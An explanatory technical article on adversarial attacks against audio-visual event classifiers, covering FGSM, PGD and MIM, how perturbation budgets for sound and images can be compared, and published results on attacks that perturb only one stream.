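# Adversarial attacks on the sound or the images alone in audio-visual event classifiers

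## What is an audio-visual event classifier, and how is one of its streams attacked?

An audio-visual event classifier is a neural network that labels the event or action in a short video clip using its sound and images together. For a clip of someone playing a cello, the right label is "cello", or "playing cello" if the labels describe actions. Social media platforms run such classifiers to filter uploads, and home-security cameras can use them to detect breaking glass or screams. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, cite both uses as reasons why accuracy alone is not enough.

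Each of the two inputs is a *stream* ("modality" in most papers). A *fused classifier* combines features or predictions from both streams. A *single-stream classifier*, which researchers train as a baseline, uses only the sound or only the images.

Like other neural networks, these classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the output wrong. A *single-stream attack* perturbs either the sound or the images and leaves the other stream clean, while a *joint attack* perturbs both. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether the clean stream keeps the prediction correct under a single-stream attack, and on which stream is easier to attack.

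### From clip to label

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, built a classifier small enough to follow step by step. For the cello clip, they use six seconds of the soundtrack, sampled 11,025 times per second (66,150 numbers), and a single frame from the midpoint of the sound.

The waveform goes into an audio network of eight one-dimensional convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the signal. The frame goes into ResNet18, a standard image network, without its final layer. Both networks end in a pooling step that keeps only the largest response of each filter, so each produces a feature vector of 512 numbers, $f_a$ for the sound and $f_v$ for the image. The classifier joins the two vectors, applies one layer of weights to get a score for every label, and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax.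 On a dataset of eleven instruments, it computes eleven probabilities and predicts the instrument with the highest one.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a clip with true label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. If the true label is "cello" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The attacks below increase this loss.

Larger systems often represent the sound differently. In 2020, Li and colleagues turned ten seconds of audio into a mel spectrogram, a table of the energy in 64 frequency bands over 400 time steps. The bands are spaced to match human pitch perception, and many systems take the logarithm of the energies, hence the name "log-mel". Ten convolutional layers and two transformer blocks (layers that relate each moment to all the others) process the table. Their visual network encodes windows of consecutive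 frames, so it can use movement, which a single frame doesn't show. Tian and Xu's experiments perturb the sound by altering waveform samples, while this one alters spectrogram entries, which makes the sizes of the perturbations harder to compare.

### Joining the streams

The 2020 paper compares three points at which a classifier can combine the audio and visual streams. In *early fusion*, the classifier attaches the visual features to the spectrogram before the audio network processes it. In *middle fusion*, it joins intermediate features from both streams, here just before or just after the transformer blocks. In *late fusion*, complete audio and visual classifiers make separate predictions, which the system then combines.

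Papers use different names for the same fusion design. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses "late fusion" for two encoders whose concatenated features feed one linear layer. The cello classifier above has this design, and neither of its streams makes a separate prediction. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) calls the concatenation of encoded features "mid fusion". Results about "late fusion" can therefore be compared only after checking the diagrams in each paper.

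The joining operation itself is usually one of two. *Concatenation* places the vectors end to end, so 512 and 512 numbers become 1,024. *Sum* adds them entry by entry and keeps 512. With a single linear layer on top, the label scores $z$ are

$$z = W_a f_a + W_v f_v + b \quad \text{(concatenation)}, \qquad z = W(f_a + f_v) + b \quad \text{(sum)}.$$

Concatenation gives each stream its own weights, $W_a$ and $W_v$, while summing applies the same matrix $W$ to both. Experiments are needed to determine how much this difference matters under attack.

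### The datasets

| Dataset | Clips | Classes | What a label names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | about 2 million | 527 | sound events |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 15,516 to about 23,600, by version | 27, 31 or 34 | human actions that also make a sound |
| MIT-MUSIC | 520 solos | 11 | the instrument |
| AVE | 4,143 | 28 | audio-visual events |
| VGGSound | about 182,600 | 309 | sound events with a visible source |

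AudioSet consists of 5,800 hours of ten-second YouTube excerpts. Its labels are weak, meaning that they list the sounds that occur somewhere in a clip without giving start or end times. One clip can have several labels. Kinetics-Sounds also comes from YouTube, but its labels name what a person is doing, such as chopping wood, ripping paper or tap dancing. Its creators picked actions that one could plausibly both see and hear, though the action may be obvious from a single frame.

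The contents of "Kinetics-Sounds" also vary between papers. Tian and Xu used 27 classes and 15,516 clips, partly because some videos had disappeared from the internet. Li and colleagues in 2022 used 34 classes, with 22,107 training and 1,504 validation clips. Yang and colleagues used 31 classes and about 22,000 clips, with three frames from each. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used 27 classes, as Tian and Xu did. Its printed count of "1,551,610 second video clips" is almost certainly "15,516 10-second clips" with a space missing.

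Tian and Xu tested on only 104 videos from MIT-MUSIC, so chance can affect the accuracy they report. A single video changes it by nearly one percentage point.

Unlike the other datasets, EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person recordings of kitchen work, and its labels pair a verb with a noun. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) uses it to attack a classifier with three inputs (visual, motion and audio), one input at a time.

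### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x_a$ for the sound, $x_v$ for the images, $F$ for the fused classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta_a$ of the sound and a perturbation $\delta_v$ of the images that make the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\; x_v+\delta_v),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_a\|_p \le \epsilon_a, \;\; \|\delta_v\|_p \le \epsilon_v .$$

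Tian and Xu set the problem up this way, as do Zhang and colleagues. The limits $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$ are the *perturbation budgets*, one for each stream, and the subscript $p$ indicates which norm is used to measure the perturbation's size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Interpreting a budget requires knowing both the norm and the units of the input.

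In a joint attack, the budgets for the sound ($\epsilon_a$) and the frames ($\epsilon_v$) are both positive. A sound-only attack has $\epsilon_v = 0$, which leaves the frames unchanged, and an image-only attack has $\epsilon_a = 0$.

Any wrong label, such as "violin" or "tuba", satisfies the objective, so the attack is *untargeted*. A *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong label. Li and colleagues left targeted attacks out of their 2020 experiments because, they said, the extra constraint makes the perturbation less potent.

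### FGSM, PGD and MIM

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x_a^{adv} = x_a + \epsilon_a\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a} \mathcal{L}(x_a, x_v, y)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss for each of the 66,150 samples in the cello waveform. FGSM moves every sample by the full $\epsilon_a$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by $\epsilon_a$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. Because that sum has 66,150 terms, tiny changes to the samples can together cause a wrong label. The image version is the same with $v$ in place of $a$. Yang and colleagues use a closely related method for the $\ell_2$ norm, the fast gradient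 method (FGM), which drops the sign and scales the gradient itself to length $\epsilon$.

FGSM relies on one gradient, taken at the clean clip, and the loss is not linear. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the $\ell_2$ norm one step on the sound is

$$\delta_a \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{\epsilon_a}\!\left(\delta_a + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\delta_a}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{\delta_a}\mathcal{L}\|_2}\right),$$

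where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{P}_{\epsilon_a}$ is the projection back into the budget: if $\delta_a$ has grown longer than $\epsilon_a$, the projection shrinks it to that length. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm the step normally uses the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips each entry to the range from $-\epsilon_a$ to $\epsilon_a$. Tian and Xu take ten steps. Li and colleagues take 20 in their 2022 paper, and in 2020 they set the number to $\epsilon/\alpha$, so a budget of 0.3 with steps of 0.01 means 30.

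Both papers by Li and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, although both state that the goal is to maximise the loss. Taken literally, the printed formula would lower the loss and help the classifier. The plus sign above is the one that fits the objective. (The "descent" in PGD's name is a leftover from minimisation problems; here the steps go uphill.)

The momentum-based iterative method, MIM, also takes many steps but keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows that. In its usual form,

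$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_{\delta_a}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{\delta_a}\mathcal{L}\|_1}, \qquad \delta_a \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{\epsilon_a}\big(\delta_a + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big),$$

with $g_0 = 0$ and a constant $\mu$ that sets how much of the past to keep. The running total steadies the direction from step to step and can carry the search past poor local solutions. With one step of full size there is no past to remember, and MIM becomes FGSM.

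### What the clean frames contribute to a sound-only attack

A sound-only attack computes its gradient through the whole fused classifier, with the clean frames as input, rather than through the audio network alone. Li and colleagues make this explicit in their PGD step in 2020, and their 2022 paper does the same for the image-only attack, with clean sound as input.

For the cello classifier, with concatenation and softmax, the chain rule gives

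$$\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L} = J_a^{\top}\, W_a^{\top}\, (p - e_y).$$

Here $J_a$ holds the derivatives of the sound features with respect to the waveform, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ has a 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. $J_a$ and $W_a$ belong to the sound stream alone, but $p$ depends on both streams, so the frames also affect the perturbation. Suppose the frames make a trumpet very unlikely but leave some probability on a violin. Then $p - e_y$ has a noticeable entry for "violin" and almost none for "trumpet", and the gradient pushes the sound features towards "violin". A perturbation computed on a sound-only classifier would not include this information from the images.

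An attacker needs the model's weights and the clip's images and label to compute this gradient. An attack that uses the model's weights is a *white-box attack*. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the model under attack.

The methods so far compute a new perturbation for every clip. A *universal perturbation* is one fixed $\delta$ intended to work on many clips, including clips the attacker never saw. In 2020, Li and colleagues computed one on the entire AudioSet training set and added it to every clip in the evaluation set. At equal budget, a universal perturbation should do less damage than perturbations fitted to each clip, since an attacker fitting one to a single clip could always use the universal one instead. Their 2022 paper also uses the word "universal", but its printed objective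 takes the maximum separately for each clip, which describes a per-clip perturbation.

### Measuring the damage

When each clip has one correct label, researchers report *accuracy*, the share of clips for which the classifier's top prediction is correct. Tian and Xu's classifier reaches 88.46% accuracy on clean MIT-MUSIC clips, or 92 of the 104 test videos.

AudioSet clips can have several labels, so papers that use the dataset report *mean average precision* (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1. The average precision for one class, such as "siren", is calculated by ranking all test clips by their siren score. Each clip that contains a siren gets a precision, which is the fraction of clips from the top of the ranking down to that clip that contain sirens. The average precision is the mean of these fractions. If the only two clips with sirens are ranked 1 and 3, it is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$.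 The mAP is the mean of the average precisions of all classes.

A drop in mAP doesn't show how many predictions an attack flipped, because a clip can lose its correct top label and still score higher for that label than most other clips. In one joint attack on Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 86.5% to 5.0% while mAP fell only from 0.853 to 0.513.

Some papers report an *attack success rate* instead. Zhang and colleagues define it as the share of perturbed clips that the model misclassifies, including clips it would have got wrong anyway. By that definition, the attack success rate on Tian and Xu's classifier is 11.54% even with no perturbation.

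### The claim about sound

The claim at issue is that a small $\epsilon_a$, with the images unchanged, is often enough to change a fused classifier's prediction, and that an image-only attack needs a larger budget. Yang and colleagues come closest to stating this. They report that on Kinetics-Sounds, $\ell_2$ PGD works better against the sound than against the images, both for ordinary joint training and for three training methods meant to add robustness. Later work, such as *SoundBreak* (2026), studies sound-only attacks on models that combine sound, video and language. Testing the claim requires comparing a budget measured on a waveform or spectrogram with one measured on pixels.

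## Can a perturbation of sound be compared in size with a perturbation of images?

The claim that sound needs a "smaller" budget than images compares numbers in different units, and a change of units can reverse it.

Suppose that changing the cello classifier's prediction takes a sound perturbation of 0.02 or an image perturbation of 0.05, so sound looks easier to attack. If we store the waveform on a scale from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1 and divide the weights of the first audio layer by 10, the classifier gives every clip the same label as before. But the sound perturbation now measures 0.2, so the images look easier to attack. In general, if $F'(x_a, x_v) = F(x_a/s,\, x_v)$, the smallest successful sound perturbation is $s$ times as large for $F'$ as for $F$, and the smallest successful image perturbation stays the same.

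The theory of Yang and colleagues has the same dependence on units. They define a clip's robustness as the smallest perturbation that brings the true label level with another label, and they measure it over both streams as one long vector:

$$P(x) = \min_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v} \sqrt{\|\delta_a\|_2^2 + \|\delta_v\|_2^2}\,.$$

Here, a change of one unit in the sound counts as much as a change of one unit in the image. The vulnerability indicator for a stream, which multiplies the weight of its margin in the fused decision by how fast that margin can change with the input, also depends on the input's scale. Storing the sound at ten times the scale divides its indicator by ten. The choice of units doesn't distort a comparison of two training methods under the same attack on the same stream, but a ratio between the streams is valid only for the preprocessing used to compute it.

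### The norm and the number of inputs

If a perturbation changes each of $n$ inputs by the same amount $e$, its $\ell_\infty$ norm (the maximum norm) is $e$ and its $\ell_2$ norm (the Euclidean norm) is $e\sqrt{n}$. The cello waveform has 66,150 samples, so a change of 0.06 at every sample has a Euclidean norm of 15.4. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet18, has 150,528 values, so the same change has a Euclidean norm of 23.3. The same limit on the maximum norm therefore allows a perturbation with a larger Euclidean norm in the frame than in the waveform, and the same limit on the Euclidean norm allows a smaller change to each value in the frame if the perturbation is spread evenly.

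The number of inputs also affects how much an attacker can raise the loss. For a linear loss with $n$ gradient entries of equal magnitude $h$, the best perturbation of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon n h$ under the maximum norm, but only by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,h$ under the Euclidean norm.

The measured size of a sound perturbation depends even on the recording's sampling rate. Six seconds of sound contain four times as many samples at 44,100 samples per second as at 11,025, so the same background hiss has twice the Euclidean length, although it is no louder.

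In 2020, Li and colleagues restricted perturbations to frequency bands of the spectrogram. Under the Euclidean norm, perturbing the low bands did more damage than perturbing the high ones. Under the maximum norm, the bands hardly differed, and Li and colleagues attributed this to the maximum-norm attack being "too potent". Much of that potency may come from the size of the perturbation. Twenty of the 64 frequency bins contain 8,000 entries over 400 time steps, so at the same $\epsilon$ the maximum norm allows a perturbation 89 times as large in Euclidean length as the Euclidean norm does.

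### The budgets in the experiments

| Work | Norm | Sound input | Sound budget | Image input | Image budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | $\ell_2$ | mel spectrogram, 400 × 64 | 0.1 or 0.3 | video frames | no image attack |
| Tian and Xu | $\ell_\infty$ | waveform, 66,150 samples | 0.06 | one frame | 0.06 |
| *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* | $\ell_\infty$ | spectrogram | 0.8 | frames; optical flow | 8/256 (about 0.031) for each |
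| Li and colleagues, 2022 | $\ell_2$ | mel filter-bank energies | 0.1 | video frames | 0.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | $\ell_2$ | input to a ResNet18 | 1.0 alone, 0.5 in joint attacks | three frames | 1.0 alone, 0.5 in joint attacks |

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* uses a perturbation budget of 0.8 for sound and 8/256 for images. The sound budget is 25.6 times the image budget, but that doesn't make it more permissive, because pixel values usually span a range of 1, whereas the logarithms of spectrogram energies can span a range of 10 or more. The image budget also covers optical flow, which records movement between frames rather than brightness. In a separate experiment on film reviews, the same 0.8 applies to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the shape of the sound spectrum, and the text attack may replace one word per sentence.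 Another attack perturbs the features that each encoder computes, with a limit of 3 for every stream. These budgets make each attack reproducible, but they don't provide a common measure of size.

In 2022, Li and colleagues used the same budget and number of steps for all their attacks, but perturbations with equal budgets can still differ greatly in size. Spread evenly over a 400 by 64 spectrogram, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 changes each entry by about 0.0006. Spread over a single 224 by 224 colour frame with values from 0 to 1, it changes each value by 0.00026, less than a tenth of one grey level out of 255. Spread over a video's many frames, the change would be even smaller. An attacker limited to whole grey levels could change at most 650 values in the entire clip, by one level each. If that scaling applies, an image-only attack that reduced accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 86.5% to 6.6%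 was far too small to see, and saving the clip as ordinary 8-bit video might even erase it. The published description of the inputs does not specify the scaling, and a different one would change these figures.

Budgets can also differ between attacks within one paper. On Kinetics-Sounds, the ordinary jointly trained classifier of Yang and colleagues keeps 11.0% accuracy under a sound-only PGD attack with a budget of 1.0, and 26.8% under a joint PGD attack with a budget of 0.5. The smaller budget probably explains why the joint attack lowers accuracy less, even though it perturbs the images as well.

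Tian and Xu state a budget of 0.06 for their comparisons of defences and their results on the AVE dataset. Their main results on MIT-MUSIC give 25.00% accuracy under image-only FGSM, while the defence comparison gives 45.19% for the undefended classifier under an attack of the same name, so 0.06 may not be the budget for every result in the paper. The horizontal axes of the curves in their appendix run only to 0.012, a fifth of the stated budget.

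### What 0.06 sounds and looks like

Waveforms often use a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, a typical recording might have a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1, RMS being the square root of the average squared sample. FGSM moves every sample by the full budget, so at 0.06 the perturbation has an RMS amplitude of 0.06. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.1}{0.06} \approx 4.4\ \text{dB}.$$

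Noise at this level is plainly audible. The signal-to-noise ratio is 14 dB for a loud clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.3, but −9.5 dB for a quiet one at 0.02, where the noise is stronger than the recording. PGD and MIM can leave some samples short of the limit, so these ratios are lower bounds for those two attacks. At a limit of 0.012, where the curves end, the clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 has a ratio of 18.4 dB.

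On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels out of 255, enough to show as grain on a smooth wall. Many systems built on a pretrained ResNet18 first standardise the pixels by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the perturbation is added after that step, 0.06 is only about 3.4 grey levels.

These calculations assume common conventions because the appendix of Tian and Xu gives the sampling rate, clip length and number of frames, but not the frame size or the scaling of either input. Tian and Xu describe the perturbations in their example frames as "almost imperceptible", which fits 3.4 grey levels better than 15. They report no listening test, so there is less support for calling the sound perturbations imperceptible.

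The size of a perturbation budget depends on the waveform's scale, which is unclear in the programming notebook *adversarial audio examples*. The notebook uses PGD to attack a spoken-digit classifier with a budget of 0.2, and its code declares an input range from −32,768 to 32,767, the range of 16-bit audio. In those units, 0.2 is less than the smallest step a 16-bit recording can store. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, 0.2 is a fifth of the maximum amplitude. The notebook's text describes almost no audible difference, but the declared range doesn't establish which scale the waveform actually had.

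### Perturbing a waveform and perturbing a spectrogram

An attacker who perturbs a waveform can save the result and play it, with only small losses from rounding the samples. Software computes a spectrogram from the waveform, so an attacker who perturbs the spectrogram still has to find a recording that would produce the perturbed version.

To compute the table, the software cuts the waveform into short, usually overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. It discards the phase (each wave's position within its cycle) and adds up the energies within each mel band. The entries of a real spectrogram therefore depend on one another. A click in the overlap of two windows raises the energy in both, and a pure tone usually leaks into neighbouring bands. An attack that changes the table entry by entry can break these relations and produce a table that matches no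 recording.

A full spectrogram with heavily overlapping windows has more entries than the waveform has samples, so most tables of that size correspond to no sound. A 400 by 64 mel spectrogram of a ten-second clip has only 25,600 entries, while the waveform has 160,000 samples at 16,000 samples per second. Some waveform may well produce a slightly perturbed mel spectrogram, but the attack doesn't guarantee it.

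The size of a change to the spectrogram also does not determine the size of the change to the waveform. Reversing the sign of every sample leaves the spectrogram unchanged, and a listener would normally hear no difference, but the perturbation measured on the waveform is twice as large as the recording.

A budget on a log spectrogram also limits change relative to the sound already there. If the entries are natural logarithms of energy, adding 0.8 multiplies an energy by 2.2, an increase of 3.5 dB, so near-silence stays near-silent. On the same assumption, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 could raise a single entry by at most 0.43 dB, and each entry by much less if the attacker spread the change over many entries. A waveform perturbation of 0.06, by contrast, is equally strong in a pause and in a loud passage, and is much easier to hear in the pause.

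Someone who can only upload a file to a platform has to perturb the waveform. Because the spectrogram computation is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient back through it and optimise the samples directly. Perturbing the spectrogram itself is a useful test of how sensitive the network is after preprocessing, but it assumes access that an uploader lacks. Perturbing optical flow directly assumes the same access, since software computes the flow from the frames. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* perturbs either the frames or the flow and leaves the other clean, but someone who edits a video file would normally change both.

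### Fairer yardsticks

The signal-to-noise ratio does not depend on the scale of the waveform or the sampling rate, but for images it depends on what counts as signal. Under a perturbation of 0.06, a frame with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a ratio of about 19 dB if the average brightness counts, and 12.4 dB if only the variation around it does. Both are well above the 4.4 dB for sound. To match the 12.4 dB, the sound budget would have to be 0.024 instead of 0.06, so on these assumptions equal budgets favour an attacker who perturbs the sound. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, common in image processing, would hide this difference because it uses the largest possible value instead of the actual signal. With a peak of 1 in both streams, it is 24.4 dB for each.

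Perturbations at the same decibel level can still differ in how noticeable they are. A loud sound can hide, or *mask*, a quieter one close to it in frequency or time. A masking model estimates how strong a perturbation can be at each frequency and moment before a listener hears it. In the cello clip, noise close to a strong overtone may go unheard while a much weaker hiss at high frequencies stands out. The Euclidean norm ignores masking. A perturbation's frequency also affects how much it harms the classifier. At a budget of 0.1, Li and colleagues found in 2020 that perturbing the lowest 20 mel bins of a sound-only classifier's input reduced mAP from 0.392 to 0.192, while perturbing the top 24 reduced it to 0.266. It would take a separate test to find out whether low-frequency perturbations are still the most damaging when all are equally audible.

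Image similarity measures are meant to do the same for sight. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small patches of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Learned measures compare the features a trained network computes for each image. Both kinds can rank perturbations of a frame by visibility, but an SSIM of 0.95 has no natural equivalent on a masking scale. Measures applied to each frame separately can also miss flicker.

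People's ability to detect perturbations can provide a common scale. An experimenter could present a clean and a perturbed clip in random order and ask participants which one is perturbed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the detection threshold could be the perturbation size at which participants are right, say, 75% of the time. If each stream's budget were set at its own threshold, the two attacks would be equally noticeable by this measure. The budgets in the table limit only the norms of the perturbations, so they don't guarantee this.

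Comparing attacks at a single budget can also mislead if the budget is so large that every attack succeeds or so small that none does. An alternative is to find the budget that halves accuracy or mAP. For the sound-only classifier in the 2020 experiments, mAP was 0.262 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.104 at 0.3, so linear interpolation puts the halving budget near 0.18. But perturbing only the lowest 20 frequency bins halved mAP at a budget of about 0.1. An attack on the whole spectrogram could have used the same perturbation, so the unrestricted search evidently missed a stronger attack. A measured halving budget is therefore an upper bound on the smallest budget that suffices.

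The perturbation size that halves a classifier's accuracy is measured in the units of the stream attacked, so the sizes for sound and images cannot be compared directly. Dividing each size by the detection threshold for its stream gives a ratio without units. If accuracy halved at a third of the audible threshold for sound but only at twice the visible threshold for images, sound would be the easier stream to attack unnoticed, regardless of how the experimenters had scaled their inputs.

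## Can an attack on one stream defeat a classifier that still receives the other intact?

If an attacker corrupts the soundtrack of the cello clip, an image-only classifier would still label the frame correctly, but a fused classifier might not be able to fall back on the frame. The McGurk effect in human perception gives some reason to suspect this, since people who hear one syllable while watching a mouth form another often report hearing a third. Tian and Xu cite this illusion as the inspiration for their experiments on classifiers with one attacked stream.

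### Accuracy with one stream attacked

PGD on either stream removes most of the accuracy of Tian and Xu's fused classifier, the one from the cello example (in per cent):

| Dataset | Clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 88.46 | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 72.42 | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| AVE | 70.40 | 20.15 | 11.44 | 1.99 |

On MIT-MUSIC, attacking only the sound reduces the number of test videos the classifier labels correctly from 92 to 14, even though the frames are unchanged. When only the images are attacked, the classifier labels 2 correctly. Random guessing among the eleven instruments would get about 9 right. An attack can push accuracy below chance because it specifically moves each clip away from its true label.

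The AVE results, from Tian and Xu's appendix, use a budget of 0.06 for each stream. On the other two datasets, the budget is 0.12 for a single-stream attack and 0.06 per stream for the joint attack, so the joint attack does more damage with half the budget in each stream. The change of budget also explains why the paper's two sets of FGSM results on MIT-MUSIC differ. Accuracy under the image-only attack is 25.00% at 0.12 and 45.19% at 0.06, and accuracy under the sound-only attack is 50.00% at 0.12 and 51.92% at 0.06. The joint attack uses 0.06 per stream in both sets, and accuracy under it is 15.38% each time.

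The budgets remain uncertain because the plotted curves end at 0.012, while the largest budget in the tables is 0.12. If the axes should be in hundredths instead of thousandths, the curves also end at 0.12. If the tables are wrong instead, the true budgets are a tenth of those stated.

Doubling the FGSM budget for the sound from 0.06 to 0.12 only reduces the number of videos the MIT-MUSIC classifier gets right from 54 to 52, while MIM at 0.06 reduces it to 21. FGSM's single long step may go well past the point where the loss stops rising. The classifier therefore gets many of the 54 videos right because the attack is weak, and the clean frames protect it less than the FGSM result suggests. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier audio-visual studies relied mainly on general methods such as FGSM and its iterative version, so even the MIM results may understate what an attacker could do.

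### Two baselines

Whether fusion helped depends on which classifier the fused one is compared with. If the attack is on the sound, that can be a sound-only classifier under the same attack, or an image-only classifier, which ignores the sound and so keeps its clean accuracy. Tian and Xu give accuracies for both comparisons at an attack budget of 0.06. In the table below, the number before each slash is for FGSM and the number after it is for MIM.

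| Dataset | Attacked stream | Single-stream classifier, attacked | Fused classifier, one stream attacked | Single-stream classifier on the clean stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | sound | 0.00 / 0.00 | 51.92 / 20.19 | 81.73 |
| MIT-MUSIC | images | 11.54 / 11.54 | 45.19 / 16.35 | 59.62 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | sound | 1.87 / 0.10 | 36.40 / 11.18 | 66.08 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | images | 18.72 / 5.77 | 26.35 / 9.63 | 35.99 |
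| AVE | sound | 1.24 / 0.00 | 40.55 / 15.17 | 65.17 |
| AVE | images | 17.66 / 5.22 | 24.88 / 10.20 | 29.85 |

In every row, and for both attacks, the fused classifier's accuracy lies between the two baselines. Under sound-only FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, its accuracy is 51.92%, while the attacked sound-only classifier gets every video wrong, so the clean frames keep some predictions correct. But an image-only classifier labels 81.73% correctly, so including the attacked sound lowers accuracy by about 30 points.

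Tian and Xu's conclusion that fusion can decrease robustness relies largely on comparing the attacked fused classifier with a clean single-stream classifier. For example, under MIM at the larger budget on MIT-MUSIC, the fused classifier's accuracy is 6.73% when the sound is attacked, a relative drop of 91.76% from the image-only classifier's 81.73%. When the images are attacked, its accuracy is 1.92%, a relative drop of 96.77% from the sound-only classifier's 59.62%. Neither drop is measured from the fused classifier's own clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also describe the integration of sound and images as a source of new vulnerabilities, which is true in the sense that an image-only classifier has no sound input to attack.

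Which comparison matters depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can alter only the sound, the image-only classifier is the best choice. If the attacker can alter either stream but not both, the fused classifier has the highest worst-case accuracy on all three datasets. Under MIM on Kinetics-Sounds, its accuracy is 9.63% when the attacker picks the more damaging stream, compared with 5.77% for the image-only classifier and 0.10% for the sound-only one. This advantage is small, and it assumes that the attacker picks the same stream for every clip. An attacker who chose the more damaging stream for each clip would do at least as much damage, perhaps enough to erase the advantage.

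If the attacker can alter both streams, the image-only classifier is usually the better choice. Joint MIM reduces the fused classifier's accuracy to 0.00% on MIT-MUSIC, 0.32% on Kinetics-Sounds and 0.25% on AVE, while the attacked image-only classifier still gets between 5% and 12%. Under FGSM, the image-only classifier also does better on Kinetics-Sounds and AVE, but on MIT-MUSIC the fused classifier gets 15.38% under the joint attack, compared with 11.54% for the image-only classifier. Tian and Xu note this as an interesting case of fusion helping, but the difference is four videos, and it reverses under MIM.

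(The image-only classifier's identical 11.54% under FGSM and MIM is odd. On the other two datasets, MIM leaves it with less than a third of the accuracy that FGSM does. One of the two numbers may be a copying error.)

A single-stream classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much an attack on that stream can harm the fused classifier. On AVE, the sound-only classifier correctly classifies only 29.85% of clean clips, so the sound carries much less usable information than the images. But attacking the sound alone with MIM lowers the fused classifier's accuracy from 70.40% to 15.17%.

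### Attacked sound and the reading of clean frames

In the concatenating classifier, a sound-only attack leaves the image features unchanged. Other designs let the sound affect how the network processes the frame, so an attack on the sound can corrupt both the sound and image features.

Tian and Xu trained such a network to find the source of a sound. It keeps a separate feature vector $f_v^i$ for each region $i$ of the frame and weights the regions by how well they match the sound:

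$$w_i = \frac{\exp(f_a^{\top} f_v^i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_a^{\top} f_v^j)}, \qquad f_v^{att} = \sum_i w_i f_v^i .$$

The weighted sum $f_v^{att}$ then replaces the ordinary image features. On a clean clip of someone playing the cello, the large weights fall on the region that makes the sound. Perturbing the sound changes $f_a$ and therefore every weight, so the classifier may draw its image features from the background even though no pixel has changed.

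In the example clips, which include shuffling cards, frying and a crying baby, the network failed to locate the sound source under attack. The attacker only maximised the classification loss and used no information about where the source was. The evidence is a set of example pictures without a count of failures, so it shows that an attack on classification can also disrupt localisation, but not how often.

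### Two clean streams against one

A classifier with three inputs should withstand a single-stream attack better than one with two, because two of its inputs stay clean. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021) tested this on EPIC-Kitchens. The classifier uses separate Inception networks to extract features from the frames, the motion and the sound, and predicts one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. On clean clips it gets 59.0% of verbs and 42.1% of nouns right. The attack is ten-step PGD on the sum of the verb and noun losses.

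| Attacked input | Verb accuracy, concatenated features | Verb accuracy, averaged scores | Verb accuracy of a classifier trained on the other two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| frames | 0.1 | 0.3 | 55.8 |
| motion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| sound | 0.1 | 0.4 | 53.9 |

The last column shows how much information the two clean inputs still contain. A classifier built without sound gets 53.9% of verbs right, 5.1 points below the full classifier, but an attack on the sound lowers the full classifier's verb accuracy by 58.9 points. Noun accuracy falls to 0.0% whichever of the three inputs is attacked.

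A simpler system averages the class scores of three classifiers, each trained separately on one input, so joint training could not have made one stream depend on another. Its verb accuracy is 56.8% on clean inputs, and an attack on any one input reduces it to 0.4% or less. The failure therefore does not require unusual interactions inside a jointly trained network.

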